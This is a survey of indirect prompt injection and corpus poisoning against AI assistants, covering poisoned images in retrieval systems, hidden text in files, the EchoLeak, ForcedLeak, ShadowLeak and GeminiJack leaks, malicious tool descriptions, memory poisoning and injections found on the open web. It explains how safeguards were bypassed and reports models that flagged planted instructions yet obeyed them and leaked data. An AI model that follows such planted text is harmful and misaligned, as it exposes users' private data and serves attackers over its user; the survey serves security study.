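Some RAG systems store each page of a document as an image and compare the user's question with embeddings of those images. This avoids the PDF text layer altogether. Shereen, Ristea and colleagues (2025), in *One Pic is All it Takes*, tested whether a single poisoned page could disrupt such a system. They started with an ordinary page image and made small changes to its pixels, using an optimisation that minimises

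$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda_R\,\mathcal{L}_R+\lambda_G\,\mathcal{L}_G$$

The first term, the retrieval loss, falls as the image moves closer to the chosen questions in the embedding space. The second, the generation loss, falls as the answering model becomes more likely to give the attacker's reply. The two weights λ set the balance between the two losses. Together, the terms express Zou and colleagues' retrieval and generation conditions as a quantity that a computer can reduce step by step.

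In the most ambitious version of the attack, a single image had to be retrieved for every possible question and make the system refuse to answer. One of the test collections had 1,000 pages and 100 questions. The researchers built the image using 80% of the questions and tested it on the rest. They gave the attacker full access to the retrieval model and the answering model. The ranges below cover three answering models.

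| Retrieval model | Correct page ranked first before the attack | Poisoned page ranked first | Poisoned page in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 21% | 90–98% | 99–100% |
| ColPali | 67% | 0% | 5–6% |
| GME | 58% | 0% | 13–19% |

A single image can affect almost every query, but in this test it did so only with CLIP, a general-purpose image model that wasn't trained to search documents and does it badly. An attacker who doesn't know which models a system uses can build the image to work against several likely candidates. When those included the real models, the poisoned page reached the top five for 33% of questions with CLIP and for 4% or less with the other two. The page never reached the top five when the candidates included neither of the real models.

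Attacks on a single question were more successful. With full access, the poisoned page ranked first in every run with CLIP, in 40–60% of runs with ColPali and in 60–80% with GME, although each pairing of models had only five runs. Shereen and colleagues also tried a crude method that requires no access, asking GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to draw an image that would suit the attack. Gemini's pictures ranked first in 60–100% of runs, but the answers only partly resembled the attacker's text. The researchers attribute this partial success to words in the pictures, which both the retrieval and answering models can read.

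Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Vis-Poison*, attacked newer models with pictures that do not rely on words. They took a real photograph relevant to a question and had an image editor change the detail that determines the answer. For a question about how many toes a rooster has, that detail is the foot, which an automatic caption would probably not mention. The caption therefore stays accurate enough to pass a text filter, and the system still retrieves the picture for that question.

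The researchers tested 1,260 questions with one edited picture for each. In collections of 30,000 images, the systems retrieved the picture and gave the attacker's answer in 40% to 65% of cases, depending on the models. The answering models included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The edited pictures also worked an average of more than 60% of the time on models that could answer correctly without any picture.

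These rates are probably higher than an attacker would get in practice. Liang and colleagues counted only the 73% of edits that passed an automatic check, and their collections consisted of general photographs, few of which would have competed with a picture of the specific subject. The pictures contain false facts but no instructions, so this is corpus poisoning, not prompt injection in the strict sense. The closest evidence here on instructions carried in images is the test by Shereen and colleagues, whose answering models had fewer than four billion parameters.

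### What conversion removes

Converting a file to plain text before the model reads it makes the problem of white text worse, because it keeps the hidden words but discards their colour, which was the only sign that someone had hidden them. People often suggest either this conversion or flattening for every file.

In a PDF editor, "flattening" usually means merging comments, form fields and layers into the page. White text stays in the file as text, and a comment that a converter might have dropped can become part of the page. "Flattening" can also mean turning the whole page into a picture and discarding the original text, which removes words that leave no visible mark.

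| Step | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting a PDF's text layer | Pictures and the words in them; the colour, size and position of text | White, tiny, covered and off-page text |
| Merging comments and layers into the page | Their separate status, which would let software drop them | White and tiny text, and often the comments' own words |
| Deleting comments and metadata | Text stored outside the page | All text on the page, visible or hidden |
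| Turning pages into pictures, then running OCR | Text that exactly matches the background, lies behind something or falls off the page; metadata | Pale or small text that OCR can still read; words in photographs and charts |
| Shrinking or recompressing an image | Some fine pixel patterns and the smallest text | Legible words and altered details; shrinking can also bring out a hidden pattern |
| Transcribing a recording | Most sounds other than speech; text on the screen | Anything the software recognises as speech |

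Paper filings have the same weakness as OCR. According to The Insider, the Connecticut plaintiff, who must now file on paper, pointed out that a paper document could still contain pale grey text when the court scans it.

A more direct check is to compare the displayed page with the extracted text, as Zhang and colleagues did with their second detector. hireEZ now uses both detectors in its products. The comparison identifies the hidden passage without discarding anything else in the file, but a person still has to decide whether the applicant meant to deceive.

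Converting an uploaded file to another format does not remove an instruction written in ordinary black type. Someone who uploads an 80-page contract for a summary is usually trying to avoid reading it, so they may miss an instruction on page 60 even if it isn't hidden in white text.

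## Email, shared files, connected tools and saved memory

When an employee links her mailbox or the company's shared drive to an assistant, the software selects what to read, unlike when she uploads a contract she has chosen herself. It may select a message she has never opened. Much of the content in these sources came from outside the company, but people tend to trust it because it sits behind the company's login, which only controls who can read it.

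### Trusted stores and trusted authors

A work mailbox is a trusted data store in the sense that the organisation decides who may open it. But the people who write its contents are not all trusted, because a mailbox exists to receive messages from other people, including some the organisation would not allow to give instructions to its assistant. The same is true of most data stores that companies connect to an assistant.

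| Store | Who can add text without breaking in |
|---|---|
| Mailbox | Anyone who has the address |
| Calendar | Anyone who can send an invitation, often before the user has accepted it |
| Support-ticket queue | Any customer, and often anyone who finds the contact form |
| Customer database | Anyone who fills in a public enquiry form |
| Shared drive | Outside partners with editing rights, and anyone whose file an employee saves there |
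| Team chat | Colleagues, guests, and members of channels shared with other companies |
| Public code repository | Anyone who reports a problem or proposes a change |
| Server logs | Anyone who sends the server a request, because the log records part of it |

*ShadowLeak*, a 2025 disclosure by the network-security company Radware, gives examples for most of these rows, including meeting invitations, customer records, Teams messages and problem reports on the code-sharing site GitHub. An example for the last row comes from Tenable, another security company, which found that planted text could reach Gemini Cloud Assist, one of Google's AI assistants, through logs. Google has since fixed that flaw.

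An injected instruction can fit in a short field. Nassi, Cohen and Yair planted text in email subject lines, calendar event titles and the names of shared files. When the user asked a Gemini assistant about their emails, events or files, the planted text entered the context. In the researchers' demonstrations, it could then make the assistant switch on appliances in the user's home, film the user over Zoom or find their location. Google added protections after the researchers reported the problem.

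Access permissions don't help much against indirect prompt injection. They usually keep an employee's assistant out of files she isn't allowed to read, but she is allowed to read a stranger's email, so the assistant can read it too. The recorded author of a document can also be misleading. If a salesperson pastes a prospect's message into the customer database, the database may list the salesperson as the author, and a rule that trusts internal records would let the message through.

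### EchoLeak

The best-documented case is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, discovered it. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, they contacted Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the patch in May. Ravia (2025) then explained the attack in detail in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*.

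Copilot answers employees' questions using their mailboxes, Office files, SharePoint sites and Teams chats. Only people inside the organisation can use it, but anyone could have started the attack by sending an employee one email.

The email first had to get past Microsoft's classifiers for planted instructions. Aim's researchers worded it as if the instructions were for the human recipient and never mentioned an AI system, and the email got through. Ravia argues that such classifiers are hard to train because injections vary endlessly and good collections of real examples are scarce.

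Copilot then had to retrieve the email while the employee was asking about something else. A short email has a single embedding, so only questions close to its subject would bring it up. Aim instead wrote a very long email, assuming Copilot would split it into passages and embed each one. Every passage covered a different office topic, such as staff onboarding or leave, and repeated the same instructions. If an employee asked about any of those topics, Copilot might retrieve a passage, even if she had never opened the email. Ravia reports that this worked for various topics but gives no success rate. He also did not know how Copilot's retrieval worked, so the embedding explanation is partly a guess.

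Once the email was in the context, its instructions directed Copilot to pick out the most sensitive information there. That could include earlier messages in the chat, documents that Copilot had fetched, and the names of the user and the organisation. Ravia writes that the attack could leak anything in the context. As he describes it, a confidential file that Copilot could open was at risk only if Copilot had already fetched it for that conversation.

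The data left through an image in the chat answer. When an answer contains a web image, the browser automatically requests it from the address given. If the model has written private data into that address, whoever runs the image's server receives the data. To prevent this, Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers, and a browser rule called a Content Security Policy allowed images only from approved domains. Aim found that Copilot failed to remove links written in a less common format, and that a Microsoft Teams service on the approved list would forward requests to outside addresses. The browser therefore sent its request to Microsoft's server, which forwarded it to the attacker.

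The researchers called this a "zero-click" attack because the employee did not have to open the email or click a link. She only had to ask Copilot an ordinary question. The email also contained an instruction not to cite it, so the answer would not have shown her that the email was the source of the problem. *EchoLeak* (2025), a later case study that draws on Aim's disclosure, lists the same three failed safeguards: the classifiers, the link removal and the list of approved domains.

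Microsoft repaired the flaw on its own servers, and customers had nothing to install. The public vulnerability record, reproduced by GCVE (2025), describes the flaw only as a command injection that let an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network, and omits what Microsoft changed. Microsoft rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the American standards agency NIST gave it 7.5. Both judged the attack to be easy and to need no account and no action by the victim. Microsoft's rating is higher because the company also counted effects beyond the flawed component and some risk to data integrity.

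Nobody appears to have used EchoLeak against a real victim. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft said no one had exploited it in the wild. The American cybersecurity agency CISA recorded exploitation as "none" on 14 June 2025, three days after the flaw became public.

Ravia and Willison disagree about how new the attack was. Ravia calls it the first zero-click attack on a major AI application to cause concrete damage. He proposes a new category for it, the "LLM scope violation", in which untrusted text makes a model use trusted data without the user's consent. This is close to David C's confused deputy. Ravia thinks a narrower category would help engineers build narrower defences, though his company also sells a defence of that kind. Willison, in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, considers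 it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. He attributes the danger to what he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to send data out. The method of sending data out was already familiar. The more important advance was in the third premise, since the user did not have to point Copilot at the hostile text.

### Three more leaks

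In August 2024, PromptArmor, which later tested the legal assistant Vincent, reported a similar flaw in Slack AI. A message in a public channel could lead the assistant to offer a link containing a secret from a private channel, and clicking the link would send the secret to the attacker. The attacker in that scenario was already a member of the workspace, whereas in the three 2025 cases below, an outsider could plant the text.

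| Case | Way in | Data in reach | Way out | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForcedLeak, in Salesforce Agentforce | A public enquiry form | Customer records, including email addresses and sales plans | An expired domain that Salesforce still approved | Salesforce restricted output to trusted addresses and secured the domain again |
| ShadowLeak, in ChatGPT's deep research agent | An email to a linked Gmail account | Personal details in the inbox | The agent's own browsing tool | OpenAI fixed it in early August 2025 |
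| GeminiJack, in Google's Gemini Enterprise | An email, calendar invitation or shared document | Whatever a search of the employee's Google files and mail returned | The address of an image | Google resolved it by November 2025 |

ForcedLeak, a flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce, is the clearest example of a trusted store that untrusted people can write to. Companies use Agentforce to build AI agents that work with their customer data. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* explains that the Web-to-Lead feature creates a web form for outsiders, such as people at a conference. SC Media describes the feature as often activated, and the form had a field large enough to hold planted instructions. According to The Hacker News (2025), the flaw affected any organisation that used Agentforce with Web-to-Lead on. Anyone on the internet could therefore add text to such an organisation's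 sales database, among records that staff work with every day.

According to Nudge Security, Noma Security, which discovered the flaw, reported it on 28 July 2025, and Salesforce began enforcing trusted addresses on 8 September. Salesforce told Infosecurity Magazine, in *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*, that the patches prevent agents from sending output to untrusted addresses. That blocks this kind of theft, but an enquiry form still has to accept whatever a stranger types.

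GeminiJack, which Noma also discovered, reached further into a company's data than EchoLeak did. According to SC Media, an employee's routine search retrieved the planted text, which instructed Gemini to run a second search, for example for sales department emails, and attach the results to an image address. The attacker could therefore choose what to look for instead of relying on the employee's question to bring it into the context. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* adds that the flaw also affected Vertex AI Search, Google's platform for building search tools.

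In Radware's test of ShadowLeak, a user asked ChatGPT's research agent to search the day's emails for information about a new employee. The agent read a genuine message with the employee's name and address, along with the attacker's email. It then opened a web address containing those details, so the attack needed no image. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's employer could not have seen it in its own network traffic, and nothing appeared on the user's screen.

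Radware reports a 100% success rate in repeated tests, but this applies only to the final version of its email in one scenario, and Radware does not give the number of tests. Its first attempts failed because the agent recognised a plain request to send personal data as malicious. The researchers revised the email several times, partly by studying the reasoning that the agent displayed, until they found a version that disguised the data before the browsing tool received it.

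All of these are researchers' demonstrations. They are good evidence that the routes existed in real products, because the vendors changed those products in response, but poor evidence of how often anyone has used them. By contrast, job applicants and litigants have planted text in real uploaded files. A victim would find it hard to notice a successful theft through a connector, though. Vendors are better placed to look, but only Microsoft has publicly ruled out exploitation, and only for EchoLeak.

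Copilot has had at least one more leak since. The Microsoft Security Response Center's 2026 advisory, *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, again required no action from customers. "Information disclosure" names only the harm, which many kinds of fault can cause, so the label does not show that this was prompt injection.

### Tool descriptions and tool results

Models usually access connected services through tools. A tool is a function, such as searching a mailbox or booking a room, that the surrounding software runs when the model calls it. Many products connect their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers a set of tools, and the assistant's software requests the list from it.

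Each tool on the list has a name, a plain-language description and a set of inputs it accepts. The software puts these into the context so that the model can determine when to use the tool. Whoever runs the server writes the description, and the model receives it even in conversations where it never uses the tool. Suppose a travel company's server describes its booking tool as needing the traveller's recent correspondence. A model that followed this description would hand over private email as part of an ordinary booking. The user may have approved the server based only on its name, and the protocol allows the server to change its tools afterwards.

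The result of a tool call also goes into the context. If the tool searches a mailbox, the result contains text the senders wrote, so even a trustworthy tool can return a malicious email. A company that vets its MCP servers learns who wrote the tool descriptions, but still doesn't know who wrote the text in the results.

In the experiments in *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, 2026), one tool's description and another's output steered a model, although neither was part of the attack being tested. The memory tool's description encouraged the agent to save organisational rules, which Leong gives as one reason why agents saved a planted rule. An email-drafting tool returned a message prompting the agent to send the email, when the user had asked only for a draft. An attacker who ran a server could write either kind of text.

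Leong also had three OpenAI models review proposed changes to a program, some of which contained planted instructions. The models often described an instruction as suspicious and carried it out anyway. Leong detected the warnings by matching keywords and treats the measured frequency as an upper bound. Even so, an agent's warning about planted text does not guarantee that the agent did not follow it.

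### Saved memory

The attacks described so far require the planted text to be present when the harm occurs. Saved memory removes that limit, because a document that an assistant reads once can affect its answers for months. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated the idea on a mock application in 2023, and two 2026 studies measured it on much newer models.

Memory also hides where a claim came from. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a marketing page that leads an assistant to record that the user prefers a certain brand of drink. From then on, the assistant treats the advertiser's claim as the user's own preference. A more dangerous example might be a note that the user always wants exported files sent to a particular web address.

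For such an attack to work, the assistant has to store the false memory, recall it in a later conversation, and then act on it:

$$P(\text{success})=P(\text{stored})\times P(\text{recalled}\mid\text{stored})\times P(\text{acted on}\mid\text{recalled})$$

Pulipaka and colleagues measured the stages separately. They tested the first stage on 700 pairings of a document with a false memory. The documents ranged from news articles and legal filings to computer code. The attacker could alter the document but had no access to the assistant's memory or to later conversations. One language model wrote and revised the planted text while another criticised the failures, and the researchers kept a version that worked across many documents. For the later stages, they tested 400 of the false memories in new conversations without the original document. Half concerned the assistant's conversation and half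 concerned actions in a simulated environment built with OpenClaw, an agent program.

The models differed greatly at the first stage. GPT-5.5 stored the false memory in up to 99.8% of cases, and Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did so in up to 95%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 15 of the 200 memories intended to influence its actions, so the attack could have succeeded at most 7.5% of the time, even if the model had recalled and acted on every memory it stored.

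That limit applies when the model itself selects what to save. Some products use a separate program, called a memory manager, that monitors the conversation and saves notes. With a memory manager doing the retrieval, the whole chain succeeded in 41.0% to 73.9% of the conversation tests and in up to 66% of the action tests where the later task was close to the attacker's goal. These end-to-end figures are the most useful in the study. The abstract also gives a range of 60% to 89% for the share of recalled memories that led to the attacker's intended action, but the introduction gives the same range for the rate at which models recalled the memories.

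Leong looked more closely at whether agents act on the instructions they store. The study tested 29 model versions from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, most of them in ten runs each. Each run had four separate conversations. In the first, the user asked the agent to find the company's compliance rules and save them, and the agent's document store contained a forged rule requiring all outgoing email to be copied to an outside auditor. The next two conversations were unrelated. In the fourth, the user asked the agent to review the saved policies and draft a status email. Leong counted an attack as successful if the agent actually sent confidential material to the attacker or another unauthorised recipient, or sent any email to the attacker's address.

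Seven of the 29 models leaked in at least nine runs out of ten, and 11 more leaked in some runs. Newer versions were not reliably safer. GPT-5 leaked in one run out of ten, while GPT-5.1 leaked in all ten. Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models mostly did not store the forwarding rule, which fits the low figure that Pulipaka and colleagues found for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a different method.

Three models never leaked in 40 runs each, but they also sent almost no email of any kind, because the user had asked only for a draft. The lack of leaks therefore did not show that they had stored an instruction and declined to follow it, so Leong ran a follow-up in which the user supplied the content and asked the agent to send it.

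| Model | Leaks when the user asked for a draft | Leaks when the user asked to send |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 40 | 20 of 20 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 40 | 5 of 20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 40 | 6 of 20 |

A model can store an instruction without acting on it, but the right request may still trigger it later. A test that stopped at the draft would have passed GPT-5.4, which leaked every time when the user wanted an email sent. The two lower figures are rough because each model had only 20 runs.

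Both studies made the attacker's task easier. Leong's document store held only three documents, two of them malicious, so the agent was almost certain to find the forged rule, and the user had asked it to save such rules. Pulipaka and colleagues gave the assistant the altered document directly. Neither study shows how often an ordinary user would come across such a document. Pulipaka and colleagues cite industry reports as evidence that memory attacks are practical outside the laboratory, including a 2026 report from Microsoft's Defender researchers on planting lasting recommendations in assistants' memories.

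Clearing the memory may not be enough to end an attack. When Leong removed the tool that nine openly available models used to recall saved facts, the attack's success rate fell to zero for eight of them. But in another test, on models hosted by Amazon, three models retrieved the forged rule again from the document store and rebuilt the instruction from it, and the attack succeeded between 32.5% and 97.5% of the time. A company that finds a false memory therefore also has to find the document it came from.

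## Web search and browsing

Anyone who can publish a web page can add to the material an assistant searches, without needing the victim's email address or a company's enquiry form. However, the attacker has less control over who the victim is, because an assistant has to find and open the page.

### From a question to a page

Suppose a developer asks an assistant why a Python package reports a missing licence. If the assistant can search, its software usually goes through five steps, and a page's author has some influence over each.

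| Step | What happens | What a page's author can do |
|---|---|---|
| Query writing | The model turns the request into search queries | Guess the queries and use the same words, or invent a product that no other page describes |
| Ranking | A search engine orders the matching pages | Add keywords and links that move the page up |
| Snippets | The engine returns a title, an address and a short extract for each result | Write the title and description, which engines often reuse |
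| Page fetch | The software downloads the pages that the model picks | Send AI systems a different version from the one people see |
| Extraction | The software converts each page into text for the model | Put instructions where a browser won't display them but the conversion will keep them |

An attacker has little influence over the model's first queries, because the model writes them before it has seen anything from the web. Once the model has read a page, text planted there can suggest the next search, much as GeminiJack did with a company's own files. Search snippets have little room for instructions, but they enter the context even if the model never opens the page.

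Extraction is the best-measured step. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) took 100 different injections from real web pages, had 13 models summarise each page once in each of four formats, and checked all 5,200 responses by hand. The models followed the planted text in 3.9% of runs when the software had stripped the page down to plain text, 1.1% with either the page's HTML (the code that defines its layout) or a structured snapshot of the displayed page, and 0.2% with the server's complete response.

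The researchers attribute this to the conversion to plain text, which removes the signs that someone has hidden a passage, as it does with white text in a PDF. But the low rates for the longer formats are partly misleading, because HTML and complete responses were too long for some models, and 20% and 26% of those runs, respectively, ended in errors. The plain-text figure could also understate the rate for injections that survive the conversion. If some of the 100 injections came from HTML comments or other content that the conversion removes, the models never received them in that format.

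### Searching, fetching and acting

An assistant that answers from a search index uses copies of pages that the search engine collected earlier. Planted text reaches it only if the page containing it ranks high enough to appear in the results. If the user gives the assistant an address to open, the page doesn't have to rank. The assistant may then contact the site directly, and the site's owner can send a special version of the page to AI systems. An assistant that controls a browser can also click buttons and submit forms, sometimes while signed in to the user's accounts, so a model that follows planted instructions could buy something or change a setting.

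In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, Sewani considers an AI low-risk if it can only summarise pages and a high-impact target if it can send email, run commands or make payments. This ordering is reasonable, but the ChatGPhish attack shows that summaries can be dangerous too.

Andi Ahmeti of the security company Permiso published an attack called ChatGPhish on 29 May 2026. The user only has to ask ChatGPT to summarise a web page where an attacker has added text telling the model to include certain links and images in its summary. According to Expert Insights' *ChatGPT Can Be Tricked Into Delivering Phishing Links From Any Web Page* (2026), ChatGPT fetched the images automatically and made the links clickable. The summary could then contain a fake security alert with a button leading to a phishing site, which imitates a real service to steal passwords. It could also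 show a QR code, and a user who scanned it with a phone would bypass the web filters on their work computer (The Hacker News, 2026).

PointGuard AI's *Any Web Page Can Turn ChatGPT Into a Phisher* adds that loading an image can reveal the user's IP address and the time to the attacker. EchoLeak could send out much more through an image. eWeek's *‘ChatGPhish’ Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures* (2026) stresses that the attack does not compromise ChatGPT. The danger is that users click the link themselves, because they trust it more when ChatGPT presents it than when it arrives in an unexpected email.

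Permiso reported the problem to OpenAI in late April, and according to PointGuard AI there was no confirmed fix when the details came out a month later. CloudEagle's *ChatGPhish* (2026) reports that The Register, a technology news site, reproduced the attack the same day. The reproduction makes the demonstration more credible, but neither account reports an attack on a real user.

### Scans of the open web

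Some people have planted prompt injections on public web pages. In April 2026 Google reported on a search for them in Common Crawl, an archive that copies two to three billion web pages a month. Google's researchers looked for well-known phrases, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions. They then had Gemini judge whether each passage fitted the page around it, and people checked the results. Most of the early matches were articles and research papers about prompt injection, which quote the same phrases.

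Google sorted most of the genuine finds into six categories:

- pranks, such as an instruction to change the assistant's tone
- guidance from authors who wanted AI summaries to include extra context
- attempts to make assistants promote a business
- attempts to keep AI systems away, including a page that lured them to a stream of text that never ended
- attempts to steal data
- attempts to destroy data, for instance by deleting the files on the user's machine

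Google found only a few, crude attempts at theft, and its example of these attempts was a website author's experiment. Google also gave an example of a destructive command, which it considered unlikely to work. It found no significant use of the more advanced theft techniques that security researchers had published in 2025.

Google repeated the scan on several versions of the archive and found a relative increase of 32% in the malicious category between November 2025 and February 2026. It gave no absolute counts, so the increase could have been from 25 pages to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Google also didn't say whether it corrected for the size of the archive, which varies from month to month. The archive leaves out sites that require a login or refuse crawlers, so it contains little social media.

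Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of the October 2025 archive for 3,963 phrases. The part they searched contained 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, separate websites). They checked the 27,860 matches and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000. They then added 3,312 injections found by searching for the same kinds of phrase in two search engines for internet-connected machines. The table covers the combined collection, and one injection can appear in several rows.

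| Apparent purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Keep AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Expose automated visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override instructions for no clear reason | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

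The number of people responsible may be far smaller than these totals. One template, an instruction to repeat a fixed piece of text indefinitely, accounts for 1,018 of the 2,042 hosts. Another, which directs users to a different site, appears 1,262 times on one host.

Much of this text would also never reach an ordinary assistant. More than half of the injections were in HTTP headers, which a server sends before the page. Browsers don't display these headers, and search tools that pass on only a page's text leave them out. Injection rates were also lower among the 10,000 most popular sites and highest among those ranked between 100,000th and one millionth.

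In the Common Crawl data, site operators had planted 81% of the injections themselves. Another 18% were in material that other people had posted on a platform, such as job advertisements, and just under 2% were in comments and similar user contributions. That last group contained only 220 injections, but they were spread across 81 hosts, so a site's good reputation doesn't guarantee that everything on its pages is safe. Planted text also tends to stay up. Of the affected pages that the researchers could find in an archive from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection.

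The counts are a lower limit. Khodayari and colleagues note that their search could miss unfamiliar wording, languages other than English, text in images, and pages that show planted text only to AI systems. Google's search for attacks had a similar bias towards familiar phrases. Both found mostly crude attacks, which are also the easiest to find by searching for stock phrases. Such a search would probably have missed the EchoLeak email, which read like a message to a human recipient.

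### What security companies have found

Most other evidence comes from companies that sell protection against such attacks. They can see data that outsiders can't, but they also have a commercial reason to make their findings sound serious.

Sewani's ten examples, also published in April 2026, come from live websites that his employer, Forcepoint, flagged by searching for stock phrases. Of the two about money, one gives an AI agent step-by-step instructions to send $5,000 through PayPal, and the other directs it to a donation page. The rest include a request for a secret key, a command to delete files, and hidden text that makes assistants credit a blogger and mention his consulting work. Sewani treats all ten as attacks and reports no victims.

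Some of the injections look more like jokes or exercises. The text that requests a key also tells the model not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the prize in a security puzzle. The blogger's hidden text asks for the word "cows" repeatedly, and another site's asks for a poem about corn. Sewani calls one injection the most technically sophisticated of the ten because it imitates one of Anthropic's internal control codes. It is in a comment labelled "AI funnies", and he interprets the label as cover in case someone inspects the code, though it may be accurate.

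Sewani also takes similar wording on several sites as a sign of organised tooling. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of their collection, but saw no evidence of coordination, and people can copy a well-known phrase independently. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, which compares the two April reports, concludes that neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

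Zscaler, another security company, describes the clearest criminal cases in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, which Infosecurity Magazine covered in July 2026 under the same title. Zscaler found a website posing as documentation for a Python package. Its author had filled the page with keywords so that it would rank highly in searches for the package or for help installing it. The author also used off-screen text to tell AI agents that they could fix an error by buying a $3 licence. The page's structured data, a machine-readable description for search engines, contained the same claim, and some agents may trust this data more than ordinary text. Ten GitHub repositories linked to similar sites.

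A second site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. It contained hidden instructions for models to rank the fake address first for searches such as "DeBank Login" and treat it as the authoritative source.

Zscaler tested both sites on 26 models. For the fake package, it built an agent with a payment tool and no spending limit, though the test used no real money. Four models paid: two versions of Llama, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zscaler doesn't state how many attempts each model had, so four out of 26 is not an attack success rate. In the DeBank test, no model accepted the fake site when it could compare it with the genuine one. GPT-5.4 accepted the fake site when its other sources did not include the official site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it had no other source. An assistant that reads several independent results may therefore be harder to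 fool than one that opens a single page.

Zscaler describes these results as "measurable real-world impact", but they come from its own test environment. The cryptocurrency wallet named on the package site had received payments, but they were larger than the site asked for, and Zscaler suspects that they came from earlier scams. The site also showed human visitors the same payment options, so even a payment of the right size could have come from a person rather than an AI agent.

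The security company Palo Alto Networks published its own cases of web-based indirect prompt injection in Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*. According to OffSeq's summary of that research, *Web-Based Indirect Prompt Injection Observed in the Wild*, these cases include the first observed use of planted text to get an advertisement past an AI reviewer. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, August 2026) reported that criminals were developing injection tools aimed at AI agents, which is evidence of intent but doesn't show that they have succeeded in stealing anything.

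TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* describes the case that comes closest to having a victim. The company Forever Security claims to have found a malicious file in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. The file had a name that coding agents associate with project instructions, and it contained instructions to install malware and send out login tokens. The company says it stopped the attack before it did meaningful damage. It assumes that a compromised website made the browser download the file, but could not confirm this.

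None of these reports names a person or company that lost money or data because an AI system followed instructions planted on a web page. There could still be victims, because scans show what a page contains but not what happened when an assistant read it, and a user whose assistant paid $3 for a licence might never question the charge.

### Between search optimisation and injection

Businesses have long written web pages with search engines in mind, and much of this is legitimate. A hotel that lists its prices in structured data helps a search engine report them correctly. If it also hides a sentence telling assistants to recommend it, that is indirect prompt injection, even though the motive is ordinary advertising. An injection can even be meant to help readers. Some page authors in Google's "guidance" category wanted AI summaries to remind readers to check the facts.

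Researchers classify these cases differently, which affects their totals. Khodayari and colleagues count promotion as offensive, alongside data theft. Google's report labels only the theft and destruction categories "malicious", so the 32% increase probably leaves out promotion. Whether the user would object to the effect is a better test than the author's motive. Someone who asks for a good hotel in Leeds wants the assistant's assessment of the hotels, and a hidden command that changes the answer harms them even if no data leaves their account.

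The effect lasts longer if the assistant saves the recommendation in its memory. Microsoft (2026) calls this "AI Recommendation Poisoning" and found over 50 different prompts that attempted it, from 31 companies in 14 industries. Help Net Security's *That “summarize with AI” button might be manipulating you* lists three ways such a prompt can reach an assistant. The prompt's writer can hide it in a page, email or document, persuade the user to paste it into a chat, or put it in a link that opens the assistant with the prompt already filled in.

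Microsoft mostly saw websites using links of this last kind, behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". A reader clicks to get a summary, but the prompt also contains an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. In Microsoft's illustration, the assistant later recommends that company for a large investment in cloud computing. Microsoft counted attempts, so its numbers don't measure how often an assistant saved the instruction or a reader acted on a resulting recommendation.

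These links are also hard to classify. The company wrote the prompt, so it is outside text, like a supplier's PDF, but when the user clicks the button, it reaches the assistant as the user's own message. A safeguard that treats web pages as untrusted and the user's messages as trusted would let it through.

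## Whether planted text is actually retrieved

Many experiments on indirect prompt injection do not test the third premise, that planted text reaches the context, because the researchers put it there themselves or, as in Leong's memory tests, leave the system little else to find. This is a sensible way to measure whether the system follows planted instructions, but it leaves a strong objection unanswered. In a real corpus, a planted document has to outrank legitimate documents on the subject of the question. An instruction to forward someone's email has little in common with a question about hotel expenses, so a similarity search should leave it out.

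Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, found that a similarity search never retrieved ordinary planted text in response to natural questions. They also found a cheap way to get planted text retrieved.

### Earlier tests

Zou and colleagues had already addressed retrieval in *PoisonedRAG*, but for planting false facts rather than instructions. Their attack begins the planted text with a copy of the expected question, so that the two are similar, and then adds a passage supporting the false answer. They reported a 97% success rate with five planted documents per question. *SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) reran the attack with one document per question and used a language model to judge whether each answer endorsed the false claim. The planted document reached the top ten results for 78.6% of questions, but the attack succeeded for only 48.2%. Much of the original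 success rate therefore depended on planting several documents and counting successes leniently.

*Rag and Roll* (2024) came closer to testing the whole chain. The study built a question-answering bot with LangChain, a common toolkit for such applications, and mixed planted documents with harmless ones. It compared documents tuned for retrieval with untuned ones, and classified the bot's answers as benign, malicious, ambiguous or incoherent.

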